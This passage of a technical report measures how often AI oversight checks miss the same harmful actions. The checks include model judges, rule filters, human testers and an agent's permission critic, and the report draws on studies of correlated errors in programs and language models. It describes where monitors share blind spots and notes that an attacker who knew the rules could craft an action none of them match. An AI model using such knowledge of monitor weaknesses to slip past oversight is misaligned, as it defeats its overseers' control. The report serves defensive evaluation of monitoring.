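It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the checks tend to miss the same cases, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

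For a panel of *k* judges, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average φ between pairs of judges into an effective number of votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent judgments divides the variance by *k*, but correlation makes the reduction smaller. With a φ of 0.25, five judges are worth 2.5 independent votes and 20 are worth 3.5. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/φ, which is 4 in this case.

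The table shows both measures for two pairs from Yang's test, and for auto mode's critic and the paid testers in Anthropic's study. The counts for Yang's pairs are derived from the published percentages.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | φ | Largest possible φ | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two model judges | 6 of 560 | 29 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
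| Rules and a model judge | 8 of 560 | 7 | −0.02 | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| Auto mode's critic and a tester | 100 of 1,053 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.8 |

When two checks have different miss rates, φ can't reach 1, because the weaker check must miss some cases that the stronger one catches. The upper limit is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)))

where *p*₁ is the lower miss rate. A φ of 0.09 therefore looks negligible but is 62% of the maximum for that pair.

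The effective number of votes suits panels that average scores or take a majority. It can mislead when a system blocks an action if any check objects. The critic and tester count as 1.8 votes, but the tester contributes very few additional catches, as shown below. Yang therefore asks how many independent layers, each with the pair's typical miss rate, would produce the same joint miss rate:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(√(*p*₁*p*₂))

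This gives 1.3 layers for the two judges and 2.1 for the rules paired with a judge. If the miss rates differ a lot, the number of layers can be well above 1 even when one check adds nothing, so Yang also reports the lowest possible value.

A check's miss rate can be a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. When Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud operations, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no additional actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the bad actions, but it caught two or three of the actions that each group of three let through, if a referral to a person counts as a miss.

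The good result for the rules has two caveats. First, developers had tuned or patched the rules using much of the test data. On a set of actions from outside the project, the rules missed more than half, and the overlap between their misses and the judges' was about midway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. Second, the test had no attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

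### Separating difficulty from other shared blind spots

A permutation test shows whether two checks share more misses than difficulty alone would produce. It shuffles one check's verdicts among cases of similar difficulty, which keeps that check's miss rate at each level but breaks any remaining link with the other check. Counting the joint misses after each of, say, 10,000 shuffles gives the range to expect from chance and difficulty.

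In a set of 1,000 bad cases with the two levels of difficulty above, each check misses 45 of the 900 easy cases and 55 of the 100 hard ones. Shuffling among all 1,000 cases gives about 10 joint misses on average. Shuffling within each level gives about 32, and 95% of shuffles fall roughly between 27 and 38. If the checks actually share 33 misses, difficulty explains the overlap. If they share 45, they probably have another weakness in common, such as a false belief from similar training data.

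Kohli runs this test on the whole panel by shuffling each judge's errors within three levels of difficulty. The average φ was 0.06 after shuffling, compared with 0.39 in the real data. For a single pair of judges, with no difficulty levels, Fisher's exact test gives the same answer without shuffling.

The weak point is measuring difficulty. Kohli used the amount of disagreement among 100 human annotators, while Yang used how other checks did on the same case. If the difficulty levels are too broad, some cases in each will be harder than others, and two checks that both miss the harder ones will appear to share a blind spot. If the measure comes from other models, it can hide a real shared blind spot, because a case that every model misses due to similar training will look hard. In Yang's data, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty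 and defined a miss.

The total joint miss rate is enough to measure how well a team's current checks protect it, but the team also needs the rate at each difficulty level when the mix of cases changes. If half of the planted cases are hard, the two checks in the example will jointly miss 15% of the planted cases, even though they would miss only 3.25% of cases in normal use. The team can correct for this by weighting each level's joint miss rate by how common that level is in real work.

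It also shows where an improvement would help. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, model a radiologist who reads mammograms with a program that marks suspicious areas. In their invented but realistic example, 10% of cancers are difficult and the pair misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the program's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers this only to 18.7%, because the radiologist usually catches those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

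### What the testers added to auto mode's critic

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, described earlier, is unusual in giving all four counts for a person and a critic judging the same commands.

| | Critic blocked | Critic allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both checks (116 × 910 / 1,053), but 110 did. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the critic blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The odds ratio, (137 × 110) / (800 × 6), is about 3.1, so the odds of a tester blocking a command were about three times as high if the critic blocked it.

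Blocking a command when either the critic or the tester objects would raise the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Dependence only partly explains why the gain is so small. Independent testers with the same low recall would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the critic allowed, while independent reviewers who caught half of all dangerous commands would have caught 58. Reviewers' attention therefore matters more here than their independence.

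If each command was a separate case, the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives about a 1 in 500 probability that the testers would catch six or fewer of the critic's misses if the two checks' misses were unrelated. The size of the effect is much less certain because it depends on those six catches. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.4 to 7.3.

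However, Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. Suppose there were 20, each shown to about 53 testers, and the critic gave the same verdict on a command every time. Two missed commands would then account for nearly all of the critic's 116 misses, and the comparison of 5% with 15% would be between two commands and 18. The critic's recall would also be less certain, because blocking 18 of 20 commands gives a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%, much wider than the two-point margin that 1,053 separate commands would give. A fair permutation test would have to shuffle the critic's verdicts between commands, keeping all the testers who saw the same command together.

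Differences in difficulty could also explain the whole overlap. Suppose half of the commands were obvious, and the critic missed 2% of them while testers caught 24%. The other half were subtle, and the critic missed 20% while testers caught 4%. Even if misses were independent within each half, about 109 commands would get past both, and testers would catch about 7 that the critic missed, nearly the same as in the study. The testers' declining attention can't explain the overlap in this way, because the critic's recall didn't change as sessions got longer.

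### How many bad cases the test needs

If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint misses in *n* bad cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/*n*.

| Bad cases tested without a joint miss | Upper limit on the joint miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors should both miss 1%, so even 300 cases without a joint miss only just rule out a higher rate. With 100 cases, the chance of seeing no joint misses is 37% if the true rate is 1%, and still 4% if it is 3.25%, as in the two-difficulty example. About 200 cases would give roughly a three in four chance of detecting the dependence in that example. The limits apply to each kind of error separately, so 300 cases spread evenly over six kinds, with no joint misses,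 leave an upper limit of 5.8% for each.

These numbers are counts of bad cases, not of all outputs, so most teams will have to plant errors to reach them. A team should plant new errors after it retrains its checks. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, warn that some kinds of testing make programs more reliable but more alike. Training two critics on the same past failures could have that effect.

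### Estimating unseen errors by capture-recapture

A team without a set of known bad cases can try capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For checks, the equivalent is the share of one check's catches that the other check also caught. If the checks are independent, the number of errors that both missed is about

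(caught only by one check × caught only by the other) / caught by both

People have to confirm that the flagged cases are bad, but they don't have to label the rest. The table compares the estimate with the known true number for each of the three pairs above.

| Pair | Caught by both | Caught by only one | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two model judges | 471 | 30 and 30 | 2 | 29 |
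| Rules and a model judge | 433 | 68 and 52 | 8 | 7 |
| Auto mode's critic and a tester | 137 | 800 and 6 | 35 | 110 |

The estimate works for the rules and a judge, whose errors are almost independent, but it misses most of the shared errors in the other two pairs. Gorbett and colleagues make the same criticism of related methods that infer error rates from agreement between models. These methods usually assume that errors are independent, which is false when models tend to make the same errors.

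The true number of joint misses equals the estimate multiplied by the odds ratio, which is about 15 for the two judges. A team can use this to see how much its estimate depends on the assumption. If it estimates 20 hidden errors and similar checks have had odds ratios between 3 and 15, the true number could plausibly be between 60 and 300. A third check lets the team estimate some of the dependence from the data, but still requires an assumption about the errors that all three miss.

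### Tests that need no labels

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing any right answers. Their method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The fraction of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on their rate of shared errors.

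For example, suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the test shows a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other 4, one or both models reject the true claim, so the test can't count those pairs. Errors are hardest to see when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers look exactly like agreement on the right answer.

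A team could ask two critics whether a command stays within the user's request and, separately, whether it goes beyond it. The team would need to word each pair of claims so that exactly one is always true, because otherwise the guarantee fails.

The bound can be far below the real rate. In experiments with 15 open models, it revealed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. Critics that rarely contradict themselves can have a bound near zero even if they share many errors. The method also can't give a useful upper limit, because without labels any agreement might be a shared mistake.

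Disagreement can also prove that a judge falls short of a required accuracy. If two judges give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on 30 of 100 outputs, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge has made 15 or more errors. If a team requires every judge to be right at least 90% of the time, at least one has failed. The method in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this to several possible grades. It searches for a set of right answers that would let all the judges meet the standard, and raises an alarm if none exists. The logic is sound, but the paper's example with two graders and 25 comparisons appears to be mistaken, because a set of right answers does exist that puts both graders above the required 50% on every grade.

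The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when judges agree on a wrong answer. To find those errors, people have to examine cases where the checks agreed. Gorbett and colleagues tested a way to choose which cases to review, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Among claims that two of these classifiers accepted, about 10% were false. Among the tenth accepted with the least confidence, 23% were false, so reviewing those first would find more than twice as many shared errors per hour as reviewing at random.

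## Measurements of shared errors among models and people

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software, such as aircraft controls and railway signals, more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. Predictions of how well this would work assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using the 27 programs mentioned in the previous section. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, both as programmers and as critics.

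### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor.

Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

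The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. That is about ten times the 127 that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

Programs from different universities shared failures, so the same teaching can't be the whole explanation. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, but 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not the specification.

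### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the majority method, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the programs needed more testing and that the problem was too small to allow real diversity. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that Knight and Leveson's programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier study by their critics (which may have used harder inputs). It also argues that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because seemingly unrelated faults in their programs often caused failures on the same input. A NASA-led project with 20 programs, whose researchers included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis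 that programs fail independently.

The reply gives only one side of the dispute. But Knight and Leveson found no statistical test of independence in the critics' papers, so the objections showed at most that better methods might reduce the overlap. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence failed for this problem, so predictions that assume it may be too optimistic, and not that extra versions are useless.

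Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment could justify assuming that programs fail independently. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take three billion runs without a joint failure.

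### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

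Most of the overlap came from one mistake. The task includes checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs in Python, Rust and Pascal used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. In each language, 419 inputs caused two or more programs to fail. The total across all three languages was only 429, so these must be nearly the same inputs.

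Using different agents did little to reduce shared failures. Among pairs of programs that each had some failures, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and removing it would have cut the average to about 173 without any voting. A team may therefore gain more by testing its checks and dropping the worst one than by adding another.

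### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Kohli measured shared errors among models that judge text instead of writing it. The study used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. On a fourth test, RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, the models chose the better of two responses to a prompt.

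| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted for independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. A team that treats unanimous approval as almost certainly correct would therefore let through many errors.

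More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%, and a method that infers each judge's error rates from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. No stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the predicted accuracy on any dataset. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points because that model's errors closely matched those of other judges.

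Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people because the majority of annotators defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. The estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable strangers picked at random, but two reviewers from the same team may have more errors in common.

### How far this carries to finding bugs

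Some of the judges' shared errors may only reflect differences in how models and people use words. In about half of the cases where all nine judges were wrong on MNLI, they answered "contradiction" and most people didn't. But ambiguity is probably not the main cause, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and about two on RewardBench.

Code review also differs because a critic has to choose which files to read and what to run, while a judge comparing two sentences is given everything it needs. Two critics might choose differently and so miss different bugs, or both might overlook the same file. Kohli also warns that the correlation could differ for code review.

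*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) comes closer to this use. It tested reviews on 150 known errors. Over three runs, two reviews by the same model found between 30.0% and 42.7% of the errors (64 at most), while one review by that model and one by a GPT model found between 44.7% and 56.7% (85 at most).

The mixed pair's two reviews both found 35 of the same errors, so each found 40% of all the errors on average. Two independent reviews with that average would have found at least 64% together. The counts imply a φ of at least 0.31, not far from the average of 0.39 in Kohli's panel. A second model was clearly worth adding here, but some of its advantage could come from being the better reviewer rather than from missing different errors.

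*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) concludes that five models largely find the same bugs in code changes, but its evidence is doubtful. It reports that combining two models' findings lowered recall from 29% to between 20% and 23%. That is impossible if the combination keeps everything either model found, though it would make sense if only findings made by both models were kept.

### The same wrong answers across 350 models

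Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models using two large collections of multiple-choice answers and a test on job applications. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the Helm collection, the models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In the collection from the company Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

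More accurate models agreed more on their errors. On Helm, a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 13.5 points higher than an average pair. Being from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5.0 points, a shared company added 6.6, and a shared base architecture added 7.6.

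Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the effect of accuracy, since two good models that both give the right answer to a question with a mistaken key would be counted as making the same error. The measure also doesn't show how often two models are wrong together. The 60% can't be used as the rate at which two critics both miss a problem, because critics that each give a pass-or-fail verdict always agree when both are wrong.

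Shared wrong answers distort scores when one model's answers serve as the key for grading another. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, 57 of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 17 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 10 of those, the judge marks 67 of the weaker model's answers correct, and its score is seven points too high.

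A judge can also underrate a model. If a stronger model gets 90 right, including 12 that the judge gets wrong, the model loses credit for those 12. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. This is another reason to label a sample from each new system, as Landesberg and Narayan recommend.

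Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions using a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Similarity also reduced the benefit of training a strong model on a weaker one's labels, presumably because a similar model's labels add less new information. If these trends continue, a more capable critic could miss fewer errors, but those it missed could be more likely to get past the other checks too.

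### Two kinds of judge that err in the same places

A critic with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments, such as whether a medical answer meets a stated criterion. Decision models work like classifiers, returning a probability for each permitted answer and writing no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but in most comparisons they weren't significantly more accurate.

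The researchers then examined the language models' verdicts on the 84 cases that each decision model had gotten wrong most confidently on graded scales.

| Decision model | Language models' verdicts that repeat the error | Expected if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

This matters for cascades like Jung and colleagues', in which an inexpensive judge passes the cases it isn't confident about to a second judge. A cascade can be more accurate than its second judge only if the first judge keeps some cases that it gets right and the second would have gotten wrong. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade that passed cases to an inexpensive language model beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. With thresholds chosen on separate data, cascades starting with Jev were less accurate than the best single judge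 on six of nine datasets. On most datasets, however, cascades matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

Here too, the judges may have been following a different convention from the human raters. On essays by English learners, people placed 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models placed at most about 4% there. Most of Jev's confident errors were also on cases where the human raters disagreed. The 96% therefore probably overstates how often the judges share a clear mistake. Still, asking another model rarely brings the verdict closer to what people would say.

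### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Several studies measured whether varying one part of a check reduces overlap in errors. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. Taking a majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. The table shows this gain as a share of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

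| What varied | All five programs the same | At least two different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most and changing the prompt barely helped, but even mixed groups achieved less than half the possible gain. Errors overlapped more on inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, which a second check is often meant to catch. Groups from a single model were still more reliable overall, at 94%, probably because the strongest models wrote many of the programs that passed an initial screening.

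Changing the prompt made little difference in Kohli's panel either. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the answers left it with about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others (0.44 compared with 0.39), and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

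Gorbett and colleagues explain why pairing models from different families may do so little to reduce shared errors. With one type of classifier reading the models' activations, pairing across families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. About half of the shared errors would have occurred even if errors were independent, and changing the family doesn't reduce that half.

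Suppose two critics each miss 20% of bad outputs and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.36, so 9.8% of bad outputs get past both. Lowering φ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping φ at 0.36 and cutting each miss rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Making critics more accurate can therefore reduce shared misses more than making them more varied. For example, reading activations instead of text reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the verdicts were more accurate. The remaining errors were at least as correlated as before.

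### Different information, tools and training

Replacing a model with fixed rules produced the largest measured drop in overlap. In the previous section's test, φ was about zero between text-matching rules and a model judge, compared with 0.43 between two model judges. However, developers had partly tuned the rules on the same actions used in the test.

The earlier experiment with stated user limits showed that the information a critic receives affects what it misses. But every critic in that experiment got the same extra sentence, so it measured recall and not overlap. Giving two critics different information might make their errors overlap less, which is a reasonable idea to test but not an established benefit. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found cases where review agents relied on a misleading description of a code change. A second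 critic that never sees the description can't make that mistake, though it would also lose useful context.

Running code can give a critic evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a failed test. In OpenAI's experiments, access to the repository and the ability to run code improved recall, but the experiments didn't show whether the remaining misses overlapped less with those of a critic that only reads. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which model-written tests concentrated on errors typical of models and neglected those typical of people. If a model misreads a specification and then writes both the code and the tests, the incorrect code may pass.

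The evidence on specialised critics is also mostly about recall. Jev and the Decider come closest to a test of overlap, and their specialised design didn't prevent shared errors. A team can fill these gaps by running the overlap test from the previous section on a critic with and without the change.

### Bugs that human reviewers missed

Yang and colleagues' benchmark gives some evidence on how far people and models overlap in code review. It uses real bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught some before the code change was merged, and people discovered the others only afterwards. Review agents then examined the original changes without being told that a bug was present.

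The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found later, counting only its top five comments. The two rates should be about equal if the agent's misses were independent of the reviewers'. The agent's odds of finding a bug were about 2.2 times as high if a reviewer had caught it, compared with 3.1 times for auto mode's critic and the paid testers.

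The agent and the human reviewers each caught many bugs that the other missed. The agent found almost two thirds of the bugs that had got past human review. People did much better here than in the study of permission prompts, where testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the critic allowed. These reviewers were working on their own projects and looking for problems.

Several things could distort the comparison. Bugs found later may be of a different kind, and some may need information that no reviewer had at the time. Tracing a bug back to the change that introduced it is also error-prone, although 37 of the 40 cases the researchers checked by hand were valid. Bugs that nobody has found are missing, so the joint miss rate is unknown. The agents scored up to 25.5 points lower on a company's private code, where more bugs required knowledge of the project. People with that knowledge may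 be especially useful there, but the benchmark didn't test how many of the agents' misses they would catch.

The overlap in errors may also grow once people work with the critic. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which model-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.
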